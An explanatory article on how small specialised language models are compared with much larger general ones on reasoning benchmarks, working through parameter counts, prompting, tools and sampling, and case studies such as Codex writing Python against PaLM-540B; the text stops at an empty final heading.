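# Comparing small specialised language models with very large general models on reasoning benchmarks

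## What is compared: model size, specialisation, prompts and benchmark scores

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training sets the numbers inside the program, called parameters, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has, from a few hundred million to about a trillion. Researchers compare models on reasoning benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions in mathematics, science, logic or programming with known answers. Larger models have generally scored higher. Since about 2021, however, academics and companies have kept reporting models that match or beat others ten or a hundred times their size, often after training aimed at that kind of question or with the help of a tool such as a Python interpreter. These results matter for what AI costs, who can run it and how much capability comes from scale. They are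 also easy to misread, because the models compared almost never differ only in size.

An example from March 2026 is OODA Loop's *Alibaba’s small, open source Qwen3.5-9B beats OpenAI’s gpt-oss-120B*, a news brief that reproduces a story by the technology site VentureBeat. It reports scores that Qwen, Alibaba's model team, published with the new model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3.5-9B scored 81.7% and gpt-oss-120b scored 80.1%. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) shows that the two models differ in more than size.

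| | Qwen3.5-9B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Release | March 2026 | August 2025 |
| Total parameters | 9 billion | 116.8 billion |
| Parameters in use per token | about 9 billion | 5.1 billion |
| Design | hybrid attention layers; reads text and images | mixture of experts; text only |
| Training compute | no figure on the model card | 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips |
| Effort when answering | "thinking" mode, on by default | highest of three settings |
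| Prompt | Qwen recommends a fixed answer format | OpenAI's default system prompt |
| Origin of the GPQA score | Qwen's own test | same figure as OpenAI's, so probably a quoted score |

Some of these differences would change the result by more than Qwen's 1.6-point lead. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 73.1% at medium effort, which would have widened the lead to 8.6 points, and 80.9% at high effort with tools, which would have halved it. The choice of benchmark also matters. In the same table, Qwen3.5-9B loses to gpt-oss-120b on problems from the February 2025 Harvard-MIT mathematics tournament (83.2% against 90.0%) and by a wider margin on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench (65.6% against 82.7%). VentureBeat reported Qwen's tournament score but not gpt-oss-120b's. The comparison is between a small general model and a large one, and neither is specialised.

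### What counts as size

VentureBeat put the size ratio between gpt-oss-120b and Qwen's 9B model at 13.5, counting total parameters. But gpt-oss-120b is a mixture-of-experts model, with most of its parameters in blocks of 128 parallel sub-networks, called experts. For each token, a small router picks four experts in each block. According to OpenAI's breakdown, the expert blocks hold 114.7 billion parameters, and 4/128 of that is about 3.6 billion. The attention layers add 0.96 billion and the output layer about 0.58 billion, which brings the total to about 5.1 billion "active" parameters per token. The layer plan that Qwen gives for its 9B model has ordinary feed-forward layers and no experts, so nearly all 9 billion parameters are used for every token. By active parameters, the Qwen model is about 1.75 times the size of gpt-oss-120b.

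Both counts are legitimate. The total determines how much memory a machine needs, and the active count roughly determines how much arithmetic each token requires. Memory doesn't follow the total exactly, because developers compress their models. OpenAI stores the expert weights at 4.25 bits per parameter, so the whole model fits in 60.8 GiB. A 9-billion-parameter model at the common 16 bits takes about 17 GiB, so a 13-fold difference in parameters becomes a less than fourfold difference in memory. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (Srivastava, Cao and Wang, 2025) allows for compression by defining a small model as one with up to about 30 billion parameters, or a larger one that needs similar resources to run once compressed.

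Published tables differ in whether they give a model's active or total parameter count. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) lists a mixture-of-experts model as "3B", with a footnote explaining that these are the active parameters. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives totals, so it lists gpt-oss-20b at 20 billion parameters beside its own 3-billion-parameter model, although gpt-oss-20b uses only 3.6 billion per token. The independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) ranks models by both counts in an article on MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, a model from the Chinese lab OpenBMB. That model scored 11 on the firm's index, against 6 for Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B, with 91% fewer active parameters but only half as many in total.

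Training compute is another measure of size, and it does not always grow in proportion to total or active parameters. The larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models has 5.6 times as many total parameters as the smaller and 1.4 times as many active parameters, but it took almost ten times as much compute to train. The slope of a plot of scores against size therefore depends on which measure is used.

The developers of many of the best-known models publish no parameter counts. Xu and colleagues list the parameter counts of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro as "N/A", yet name Gemini 3 Pro among rivals "orders of magnitude larger" than their own. That may well be true, but it is an estimate, as is every size ratio that involves a closed model.

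### Specialised models and prompted models

A specialised model is one whose developers trained it mainly for one kind of task. Specialisation can begin as early as pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) added 23 gigabytes of mathematics exercises to the pretraining of small GPT-2 models. The smallest, with 0.1 billion parameters, then scored 5.4% on their benchmark, close to the 5.6% of a GPT-3 model 130 times larger. OpenAI's interface did not allow them to give GPT-3 the same exercises, so the models in this early comparison differed in both training and size, and both failed nearly every problem.

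Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on solved examples of the task. If a larger model wrote those examples, the procedure is called distillation. In *TinyGSM* (2023), GPT-3.5 wrote school-level word problems with solutions in Python, and fine-tuning on them raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on the actual benchmark from 44.6% to 68.2%. Reinforcement learning needs no worked solutions. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answer or runs the code, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Developers can combine these methods. VibeThinker-3B used all of them, starting from a base model pretrained on code.

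Prompting does not change a model's parameters, as Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) point out in *PAL* for worked examples placed before a question. The examples influence the answer to that question, and the user has to send them again with the next one.

General models can also receive specialised training, which blurs the line between the two categories. OpenAI pretrained the gpt-oss models with a focus on science, mathematics and code, then applied reinforcement learning on problems in the same fields and taught the models to use Python. Such a model is general in the sense that nobody tuned it for the benchmark in question, but it has had a lot of training in mathematics.

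### The benchmarks

Six benchmarks recur in these comparisons. The last column gives the weight of a single question in the score, which matters when the gap between two models is small.

| Benchmark | Number of questions | Form | One question is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 in the test set | school word problems with a numerical answer | 0.08 points |
| MATH | 5,000 in the test set | competition problems with a short exact answer | 0.02 points |
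| MATH-500 | 500 taken from the MATH test set | as MATH | 0.2 points |
| AIME | 30 a year, in two papers of 15 | competition problems with an integer answer from 0 to 999 | 3.3 points |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 tasks, most with 250 questions | puzzles in logic, language and counting | about 0.4 points within a task |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | multiple choice in biology, physics and chemistry, four options | 0.5 points |

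Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They paid people to write problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. MATH is much harder, with problems covering seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 of them to university students, one who disliked mathematics solved 8 and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18. AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest with new papers every year, so labels such as AIME 2025 give the year. Past AIME problems are also among the hardest items in MATH. GPQA Diamond depends more on knowledge, and OpenAI attributes gpt-oss-20b's weaker results there to its smaller size.

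Software usually marks the answers, and it can reject many correct ones. Srivastava and colleagues had people grade 100 GSM8K answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by Meta, and the graders accepted 81. A widely used automatic tool, lm-eval-harness, accepted 22. According to Srivastava and colleagues, rigid marking affects small models most because they are worse at keeping to a required answer format.

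### From a question to a score

In one problem, paraphrased from Gao and colleagues, Olivia has 23 dollars and buys five bagels at 3 dollars each, and the task is to find how much she has left. The answer is 8 dollars, and there are many ways to get a model to produce it.

A zero-shot prompt contains the question and perhaps an instruction. A few-shot prompt puts a handful of solved problems in front of it. If those examples show bare answers, the model tends to reply with a bare "8". If they show the steps, the model writes steps too, along the lines of "five bagels cost 15 dollars, and 23 minus 15 is 8". This is chain of thought. The steps do real work: Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model to write out its solutions and got 20.6% on GSM8K, against 5.2% when they trained it to give the answer at once. In program-aided answering the examples contain code, and the model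 writes something like

`money_left = 23 - 5 * 3`

which a Python interpreter runs. The model still has to understand the problem and set up the sum, but it can no longer slip in the arithmetic.

Benchmark scores depend partly on how the prompt is worded. The survey *Reasoning with Language Model Prompting* (Qiao, Ou and colleagues, 2022) reports that even a tiny change in the choice of worked examples may cause a large drop in accuracy. More recent models depend less on examples because they are trained to reason at length. For example, gpt-oss-20b writes an average of over 20,000 tokens per AIME problem.

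The same model can get different scores depending on how many answers it gives to each question and how they are scored. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token, so it yields one answer per question. Sampling can give a different text each time. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model answers the bagel question 40 times and gets 8 in 26 of them, 38 in nine because it added where it should have subtracted, and other wrong answers in the remaining five. A majority vote over the 40 returns 8, which is correct, and scores 1. Pass@1, the average chance that a single attempt is right, is 26/40, or 0.65. Greedy decoding scores 1 or 0, depending on whether the most likely tokens lead to 8.

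Instead of taking a vote, one can use a verifier, a second model that scores candidate solutions so that the best can be kept. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions per problem, let a verifier choose, and found the gain about equal to that from a 30-fold increase in model size. These methods require more computation, which is roughly proportional to active parameters × tokens per answer × number of answers. By this estimate, a 3-billion-parameter model voting over 40 answers does as much arithmetic as a 120-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters and answers once at the same length.

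### What the reported gap contains

Write S(m, a) for the accuracy of model m on some benchmark with method a, where "method" takes in the prompt, any tools, the decoding, the number of samples and the limit on length. The gap in a headline is then

gap = S(small, a) − S(large, b)

with a different method on each side. Adding and subtracting S(small, b) splits it in two:

gap = [S(small, a) − S(small, b)] + [S(small, b) − S(large, b)]

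The left bracket is the gain from the small model's better method, and the right bracket compares the two models on equal terms. OpenAI's GPQA Diamond scores, without tools, provide an example. At low and high effort, gpt-oss-20b scored 56.8% and 71.5%, and gpt-oss-120b scored 67.1% and 80.1%. Someone who ran the small model at high effort and the large one at low effort could truthfully report that the 20b model beats the 120b model by 4.4 points. That difference splits into 14.7 points from the extra effort and −10.3 from the model. Splitting through S(large, a) instead gives 13.0 and −8.6, so the contribution of effort depends on which model is used to measure it.

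The difference in score between two models reflects both their sizes and every difference in their training, including any specialisation of the small model. Separating these effects also requires the small model's score before its special training. *TinyGSM*, for example, reports a rise from 44.6% to 68.2% after such training.

Readers tend to confuse three questions. One is which system (a model plus its method) scored higher. The reported gap shows this directly, and someone choosing what to run on a laptop may need nothing more, though Qwen's 1.6-point gap on GPQA Diamond amounts to about three questions out of 198.

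Another comparison measures what a method adds to a model, which requires keeping the model fixed. With tools, gpt-oss-20b went from 91.7% to 98.7% on AIME 2025, a gain of 7.0 points. That score is 6.2 points above gpt-oss-120b without tools. With the same tools, gpt-oss-120b reaches 97.9%, which reduces the smaller model's lead to 0.8 points, or about a quarter of one exam problem.

Testing whether size matters requires models of several sizes with the same training recipe and the same method. Comparisons across developers are poor evidence because recipes vary so much. Srivastava and colleagues measured 91.8% on GSM8K for Qwen2.5 and 54.8% for Mistral, both with 7 billion parameters. Cobbe and colleagues held the recipe fixed. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models of different sizes on the same problems and found that accuracy rose with size. They extrapolated this trend to estimate that a model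 would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K. Two years later, *TinyGSM* reported more than 80% from a 1.3-billion-parameter model with distilled training data and a verifier. The trend was probably sound for the recipe Cobbe and colleagues used, but their estimate was several million times the size of the TinyGSM model.

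## Comparisons with a published score: Codex writing Python against PaLM-540B

The best-known claim that a smaller model beat a much larger one dates from late 2022. Gao and colleagues had OpenAI's Codex, a language model trained on program code as well as ordinary text, solve GSM8K problems by writing Python. It got 72.0% right, 15.1 points more than the 56.9% that Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM had scored with chain of thought. Google kept PaLM closed, and Gao and colleagues took its score from a Google paper instead of running the model themselves. They did run Codex in many versions, and those runs show where a good part of the lead came from.

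### The method on one problem

Gao and colleagues introduce their method with a word problem that a model using chain-of-thought gets wrong. A bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and takes back 6 that a shop returns, and the model must work out how many are left. It adds the sales to get 132, then calculates 200 − 132 − 6 = 62. The right answer is 74, because the returned loaves should be added.

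For program-aided answering, the GSM8K prompt has eight worked examples, with programs that leave out the final answers. Given the bakery question, the model writes something like this:

```
loaves_baked = 200
loaves_sold = 93 + 39
loaves_returned = 6
answer = loaves_baked - loaves_sold + loaves_returned
```

A Python interpreter then runs the program once and returns 74. The model never sees the result.

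The bakery problem is a slightly odd example of the interpreter's benefit, because the arithmetic in the wrong answer is correct: 200 − 132 − 6 is 62. The model subtracted where it should have added, and a program with the same mistake would also return 62. Errors of this sort are common. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, examined 45 wrong answers from a 62-billion-parameter PaLM and attributed 20 to misunderstanding the question, 18 to a missing step and 7 to other causes. Asked how many 6-inch pieces come from 4 feet of wire, that model multiplied 4 by 6, an error Python would not have fixed. PaLM-540B converted the feet to inches first and got it right.

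### What they ran and what they copied

Gao and colleagues used code-davinci-002, a version of Codex, with greedy decoding. Where a chain-of-thought prompt already existed, they kept its example problems and rewrote the solutions as programs. This was a careful choice, because new examples would have made it impossible to separate the effect of the Python from that of the examples. The developers of a similar method did pick new examples for each benchmark at about the same time. Gao and colleagues also ran the mathematics benchmarks three times with the examples in different orders, and the GSM8K score for Python hardly changed.

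The PaLM scores come from Wei and colleagues, whose worked examples Gao and colleagues reused. A third model, Minerva-540B, is PaLM with further training on mathematical text, and its scores come from another Google paper.

A score quoted from another paper depends on that team's prompt layout, answer marking and copy of the model, none of which appear in the table. Google's own papers show how much this can matter. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (Tay, Wei and colleagues, 2022) lists PaLM-540B at 54.9% on GSM8K and Minerva-540B at 57.8%, both with chain of thought, while Gao and colleagues quote 56.9% and 58.8%. Tay and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy. With their PaLM figure, Codex's lead would be 17.1 points. They also continued PaLM's training for a few days with a different objective, which added about 0.16% to the number of training tokens, and its GSM8K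 score rose to 58.5%. PaLM-540B's GSM8K scores therefore span about 3.6 points with no change in model size.

The baseline score for Codex with chain of thought also differs between papers. Wei and colleagues measured 63.1%, and Gao and colleagues measured 65.6% with the same eight examples.

### Splitting the lead

Because Gao and colleagues ran Codex with chain of thought as well as with Python, the lead over PaLM splits in the way the previous section described. Moving from PaLM to Codex, with chain of thought on both sides, gives 65.6 − 56.9 = 8.7 points. Moving Codex from chain of thought to Python gives 72.0 − 65.6 = 6.4. More than half of the famous 15 points therefore has nothing to do with writing programs. (With the 63.1% that Wei and colleagues measured, the split would be 6.2 and 8.9, which reverses the order. This is a reason to distrust small differences between the two parts.)

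The paper has PaLM scores for eight other benchmarks: six older sets of school word problems (SVAMP to MultiArith in the table) and two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, about a table of penguins and about dates. The same subtraction works for all of them.

| Benchmark | PaLM, chain of thought (quoted) | Codex, chain of thought | Codex, Python | Lead over PaLM | From changing the model | From changing the method |
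|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.9 | 65.6 | 72.0 | 15.1 | 8.7 | 6.4 |
| SVAMP | 79.0 | 74.8 | 79.4 | 0.4 | −4.2 | 4.6 |
| ASDiv | 73.9 | 76.9 | 79.6 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| SingleEq | 92.3 | 89.1 | 96.1 | 3.8 | −3.2 | 7.0 |
| SingleOp | 94.1 | 91.9 | 94.6 | 0.5 | −2.2 | 2.7 |
| AddSub | 91.9 | 86.0 | 92.5 | 0.6 | −5.9 | 6.5 |
| MultiArith | 94.7 | 95.9 | 99.2 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| Penguins | 65.1 | 79.2 | 93.3 | 28.2 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
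| Dates | 65.3 | 64.8 | 76.2 | 10.9 | −0.5 | 11.4 |

On five of the nine benchmarks with a published PaLM score, PaLM beats Codex when both use chain of thought, and Codex leads only when it writes Python. On the other four, including GSM8K, the benchmark cited in the abstract, Codex already leads with chain of thought. Gao and colleagues write that their method outperforms much larger models on all 13 of their tasks, but four of the 13 have no published PaLM score, so on those Codex with Python is compared only with Codex without it.

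Majority voting over 40 sampled answers per question narrows the gaps between the models. Codex scores 80.4% on GSM8K with Python and 78.0% with chain of thought, while PaLM scores 74.4%. The lead over PaLM falls to 6.0 points, of which 3.6 come from using Codex instead of PaLM and 2.4 from using Python instead of chain of thought. Minerva scores 78.5% with the same number of samples, so Codex leads it by 1.9 points with Python but trails it by 0.5 with chain of thought.

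Minerva is the same size as PaLM but specialised in mathematics, so the difference between their scores is roughly the effect of mathematical training at a fixed size. On GSM8K, Minerva scored 1.9 points higher than PaLM in the figures Gao and colleagues quote, and 2.9 points higher in those of Tay and colleagues. Tay and colleagues also found Minerva well behind PaLM on other benchmarks, with 37.2% against 44.8% on BIG-Bench Hard and 61.9% against 76.4% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning.

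Codex against PaLM is the most cited case of a smaller model beating a larger one, but the size of Codex is not known. Gao and colleagues give parameter counts for PaLM, Minerva and two other models but not for Codex, and OpenAI appears never to have published one for code-davinci-002. OpenAI used the name "Davinci" for its largest GPT-3 models, which had 175 billion parameters, so people have often assumed that this Codex was about as big. If so, PaLM was about three times larger, but that is a guess based on the name.

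### The missing run

The lead could also be split by measuring the method's effect on the larger model, as with gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, but that requires running PaLM with the Python prompt, which nobody outside Google could do. Gao and colleagues mention, in their discussion of related work, that PaLM's developers had tried something similar, having it write Python for GSM8K, and got lower accuracy than with chain of thought. If that result held for Gao and colleagues' own prompt, the method would lower PaLM's score, and the change of model would account for more than the full 15.1 points.

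The comparison between Codex writing Python and PaLM-540B may not hold, because the prompts differed. Writing Python also helps some models much more than others, as Gao and colleagues found when they tried the method on OpenAI's text models.

| Model | Chain of thought | Python | Gain from Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 26.5 | 8.6 | −17.9 |
| text-davinci-002 | 46.9 | 65.8 | +18.9 |
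| text-davinci-003 | 65.3 | 69.8 | +4.5 |
| code-davinci-002 (Codex) | 65.6 | 72.0 | +6.4 |

Their explanation is that a model has to be good enough at code before the method helps, and the first row fits that well. Two older, weaker Codex models scored lower overall, but Python improved their scores by a similar proportion.

This leaves a very wide range for the comparison with PaLM. If PaLM had gained as much as Codex did, it would have reached 63.3%, still 8.7 points behind Codex. With text-davinci-002's gain, it would have reached 75.8% and beaten Codex. The result from Google's own attempt suggests a bigger Codex lead. The data support the claim that Codex with Python beat PaLM with chain of thought, but they can't settle how PaLM would have done on equal terms.

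### What the interpreter adds

Avoiding arithmetic mistakes seems to explain about a third of the 6.4 points Codex gained from writing Python programs. Wei and colleagues had already measured the effect of correcting arithmetic alone. They let the model finish its chain of thought, then recomputed every equation with a small Python program and carried the corrected results into later equations. This added 2.3 points for Codex and 1.7 for PaLM.

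Gao and colleagues measured the interpreter's contribution by removing it. They added the final answer to each program in the prompt, so that the model had to write the code and then state the result itself. The score fell from 72.0% to 23.2%, only 3.5 points above the score for answering with no reasoning. They conclude that the main benefit comes from the interpreter and not just from a better prompt. The result clearly shows that writing a program helps little if nothing runs it. The test is a less fair comparison with chain of thought, which works out each intermediate number on the way, whereas here the model had to go straight from unevaluated code to the answer.

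Other checks suggest that laying out the steps matters a great deal even when Python does all the arithmetic. When the examples in the prompt reduced each solution to a single expression, such as `return 5 + 2 + 2`, the score was 47.8%, which is 24 points below the score for full programs run with the same interpreter. Gao and colleagues describe the single-expression result as the level of direct answering, but direct answering scored only 19.7%.

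Variable names also affect the score, although Python runs the same whether a quantity is called `money_left` or `e`. Replacing the meaningful names with single letters cut the GSM8K score from 71.8% to 59.0%, below chain of thought, and adding English comments brought it back to 69.0%. The names seem to serve some of the same purpose as the sentences in a chain of thought. Because the successful version uses both Python and words, the experiment is not quite a comparison of one against the other.

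Writing Python also helped Codex with least-to-most prompting, where the model first breaks the problem into sub-questions. Solving those sub-questions in Python raised its accuracy from 67.2% to 72.8% on 500 GSM8K problems and from 75.2% to 78.2% on 500 SVAMP problems.

### Larger numbers

About half of the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8, which makes the arithmetic easier for a model that has to calculate without running code. Gao and colleagues therefore built GSM-Hard by replacing one number in each question with a random one of up to seven digits. Codex's accuracy fell from 65.6% on GSM8K to 23.1% on GSM-Hard with chain of thought, and from 72.0% to 61.2% when it wrote Python.

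Of 25 chains of thought compared before and after the numbers in the questions were made larger, 16 were nearly identical, so in most cases the model still used the right method but got the arithmetic wrong. One question asks for the price of a bag after a 5% discount. When the original price was 140 dollars, Codex correctly answered 133. When the price was changed to 3,921,772.0722 dollars, it again took 95% but answered 3,730,654.0682, about 5,000 dollars too much.

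The 38-point gap on GSM-Hard is less impressive than it looks, partly because of how the answer key was made. Working out 1,319 new answers by hand would have taken too much work, so Gao and colleagues took programs that Codex had written, kept those that answered the original question correctly, and ran them again with the new number. They worked out only 50 answers by hand. But a program can get the original answer right by luck and then give a wrong answer with the new number. Wei and colleagues quote a problem in which Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of ping pong and 25% more in the next 20. A model turned this into 4 + 20 × 0.25, which treats minutes as points but still gives the correct answer, 9. If the 4 becomes 4,000, the formula gives 4,005 when the answer should be 9,000. Gao and colleagues checked 25 of their programs by hand and found no such case, so this is probably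 rare, but any wrong answers in the key would favour Codex writing Python, the method that produced them.

The new questions are also strange. One has a bumper car rink with 75 cars, of which 9,318,738 are red. This strangeness may be part of why the Python score fell by 10.8 points. Python calculates correctly with seven-digit numbers, so some of the programs must have changed along with the numbers.

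The GSM-Hard results show convincingly that a language model without a calculator is bad at long multiplication. They have no bearing on model size, because they include no score for PaLM or for Codex with the simple calculator of Wei and colleagues, which would have been the natural comparison.

### Tools on one side only

In 2022, researchers added tools to existing models. Developers now train models to call Python and search the web, so large models usually have a version with tools too. Published comparisons still mix models with and without tools. OpenAI's main chart for gpt-oss compares its models with the older o3-mini on AIME, and OpenAI states in a footnote that o3-mini had no tools. *AgentMath* (2025) puts o3-mini at 87.3% on AIME 2024. The smaller gpt-oss model, gpt-oss-20b, scores 8.7 points higher than that with tools and 4.8 points higher without them.

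*AgentMath* marks which models had tools and lists some models both with and without them. With tools, OpenAI's o3 rises from 88.9% to 98.4% on AIME 2025, and o4-mini from 92.7% to 99.5%. Both gains are larger than most of the leads that people argue about. For small models, training seems to matter more than tools. CoRT-1.5B scores 43.1% on AIME 2024 with tools, while DeepScaleR-1.5B, which started from the same base model, scores 40.0% without them. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-1.5B, also without tools, scores 55.5%.

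OpenAI ran both sizes of gpt-oss with and without tools, which Gao and colleagues could not do with PaLM. The table compares the small model with tools to the large model with and without them. It includes Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert questions, and Codeforces, a programming contest site where the score is a rating.

| Benchmark and effort | gpt-oss-20b with tools | gpt-oss-120b without tools | Small model's lead | gpt-oss-120b with tools | Small model's lead |
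|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, low | 57.5 | 50.4 | +7.1 | 72.9 | −15.4 |
| AIME 2025, medium | 90.4 | 80.0 | +10.4 | 91.6 | −1.2 |
| AIME 2024, medium | 86.0 | 80.4 | +5.6 | 87.9 | −1.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, high | 17.3 | 14.9 | +2.4 | 19.0 | −1.7 |
| Codeforces rating, high | 2516 | 2463 | +53 | 2622 | −106 |
| GPQA Diamond, high | 74.2 | 80.1 | −5.9 | 80.9 | −6.7 |

In five of the six rows, the small model beats the large one when only the small model has tools, and loses when both have them. The exception is GPQA Diamond, where tools barely help either model. One developer made all the models and ran all the tests, but because both sizes come from the same recipe, the comparison isolates the effect of tools about as cleanly as any available.

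With both runs available for the large model, the small model's lead can be split in two ways. On AIME 2025 at medium effort, the small model with tools leads the large model without them by 10.4 points. Tools add 18.3 points to the small model's score, which is 7.9 points below the large model's when neither has tools. Alternatively, tools add 11.6 points to the large model's score, and the small model is 1.2 points behind when both have them. Tools therefore narrowed the gap between the sizes at medium effort. At low effort, they helped the small model slightly less than the large one (20.4 points against 22.5), and the gap grew. Tools can also lower scores. At low effort, the Codeforces rating of gpt-oss-20b falls from 1366 to 1251 when it gets a terminal, much as text-davinci-001 did worse when writing Python.

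Scores reported "with tools" can also come from different conditions. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b calls a file-editing tool named apply_patch whenever it edits a file, even if no one has defined such a tool. When the researchers defined the model's familiar tools in the developer message, as OpenAI's documentation recommends, the model still failed to call them reliably. It called them reliably when they moved the same definitions to the system message. Someone who followed the documentation could easily have recorded a weak "with tools" score for a model that uses tools well.

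### Looking things up against remembering them

Namazu Small, which the Japanese company Sakana AI announced in November 2026, shows how tool access affects the importance of size. Sakana AI took the pretrained version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has 30 billion parameters, and did all the later training itself, emphasising web research and answering from long documents. Namazu Small was compared with Nvidia's finished Nano and with Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters. Both Nvidia models are mixture-of-experts designs. Nano has 3 billion active parameters and Super has 12 billion, so Super is four times larger in both total and active parameters.

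Sakana AI reports running all three models itself rather than quoting published scores, using the recommended settings for the Nvidia models. Over 25 benchmarks, Namazu Small averages 60.1, Super 56.2 and Nano 50.2. *Sakana's 30B Namazu Small Beats Nvidia's 120B Nemotron Super on 25 Benchmarks* (Faisal, 2026) gives these averages, and Sakana's table confirms them. Averaging the same table by category gives less even results.

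| Category | Benchmarks | Nemotron 3 Nano (30B) | Nemotron 3 Super (120B) | Namazu Small (30B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 9 | 49.3 | 54.6 | 59.9 |
| Long documents and instructions | 8 | 53.9 | 56.4 | 67.1 |
| Knowledge from memory | 8 | 47.6 | 57.8 | 53.2 |

Namazu Small beats Super on 13 benchmarks and loses on 12, so the headline result about size is close. Its biggest win, on the web-research test BrowseComp (73.5 against 36.1), accounts for almost two fifths of its lead in the overall average. Super wins seven of the eight memory benchmarks. SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, is probably the plainest test of recall, and Super scores 18.1 on it, Nano 9.1 and Namazu Small 6.8. However, Namazu Small beats Nano on six of the eight memory benchmarks and trails it only on SimpleQA Verified and Japanese SimpleQA.

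Nano is a control of the kind the PaLM comparison lacked, because it has the same base and size as Namazu Small but different later training. Sakana's training adds 9.8 points over Nvidia's and the smaller size loses 6.0, which leaves the 3.8-point lead. This calculation assumes that Super would not have gained from Sakana's training, which nobody has tried. The post also doesn't describe the search tool or say how many searches each model could make, and Sakana AI chose the benchmarks. A model trained to search for a long time has an advantage on BrowseComp that it might lose under a different search limit. According to Faisal, no public weights were available on launch day for anyone else to check the results.

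## Developers' reports: small models trained for the task against large models prompted for it

Codex and PaLM both received a prompt with eight solved examples. Many developers' reports compare models on less equal terms, with the small model trained on thousands of questions like those in the benchmark and the large one given a few examples in its prompt, or none. If the small model scores higher, the result reflects training as well as size, and if a larger model wrote the training examples, part of the score is also due to that model.

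### A small T5 against PaLM

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) reported in *Distilling Step-by-Step!* that a 770-million-parameter version of T5, an older Google language model, could beat PaLM-540B. They used four datasets. In e-SNLI and ANLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. CQA contains commonsense questions, and SVAMP contains word problems.

They first prompted PaLM with about ten solved examples and had it write an answer and a rationale (a short chain of reasoning) for every training question. T5 then learned two jobs at once. When a question began with the tag "[label]" it had to give the answer, and when it began with "[rationale]" it had to write out the reasoning. The training minimised

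loss = label loss + λ × rationale loss

where each loss measures how badly the model predicts the target text and λ sets the weight of the second job. At test time T5 gives only the answer, so it no longer needs PaLM.

When trained with all the human-labelled data, a 220-million-parameter T5 beat prompted PaLM on e-SNLI, and the 770-million version beat it on ANLI and SVAMP. Beating it on CQA took the 11-billion version. PaLM's rationales contributed less to these results than the paper's title suggests. Fine-tuning the smallest T5 on human labels alone gave 88.4% on e-SNLI, and adding the rationales raised that to 89.5%. They added 1.1 points on CQA and 2.9 on SVAMP. The gain was larger on ANLI, from 43.6% to 49.6%, but rationales from GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, produced most of that gain (48.2%).

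T5 was trained on a whole training set, while PaLM was prompted with about ten examples. Hsieh and colleagues included a stand-in for a trained PaLM, which they call PINTO tuning: a 220-million-parameter T5 learns to turn PaLM's output into an answer. The small models beat that too. But PINTO tuning leaves PaLM's own parameters unchanged, and the added T5 can only work from the reasoning PaLM produces. Hsieh and colleagues concede in a footnote that other ways of tuning PaLM may do better, but they set these aside because of the computation required. That is a fair reason for a company deciding what to deploy, but it leaves open how a tuned PaLM would have scored. It would probably have won, since size still mattered among the T5 models with the same training, and on CQA only the largest was good enough.

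### What the small model forgets

Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning*, measured what a small model loses when it specialises, which developers rarely report. They started from FlanT5, Google's version of T5 trained to follow instructions. For each of about 7,000 GSM8K training questions, code-davinci-002 wrote 40 solutions, and Fu and colleagues kept the roughly 130,000 with the right answer. OpenAI's interface also returned the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each step, and they trained FlanT5 to match them.

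The table gives scores before and after this training.

| FlanT5 size | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard, direct answers | BIG-Bench Hard, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3.0 → 13.4 | 24.2 → 3.1 | 25.9 → 0.1 |
| 760 million | 6.9 → 20.2 | 30.3 → 6.5 | 30.9 → 0.3 |
| 3 billion | 13.5 → 22.4 | 39.9 → 3.2 | 35.8 → 0.0 |
| 11 billion | 16.1 → 27.1 | 47.4 → 19.6 | 41.8 → 0.0 |

Many BIG-Bench Hard tasks are multiple choice, so a score of zero is worse than guessing and probably means the models had stopped producing answers in a usable form. Fu and colleagues argue that the loss comes from limited capacity, because a small model has to give up general ability to gain a special one. That may be right, but they trained the models only on arithmetic word problems, and a model of any size might forget a good deal after such narrow training.

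They also describe the specialised 11-billion-parameter model as on par with LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, and slightly below a 60-billion-parameter PaLM. Averaged over GSM8K and three other sets of word problems, it scores 40.8%, LaMDA about 36% and PaLM 53.4%, so its deficit to PaLM is about 13 points, which is hard to call slight. FlanT5 already averaged 36.0% before any of the special training, about the same as LaMDA. On GSM8K, the teacher, code-davinci-002, scored more than twice as high as its best student.

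### The same training at two sizes

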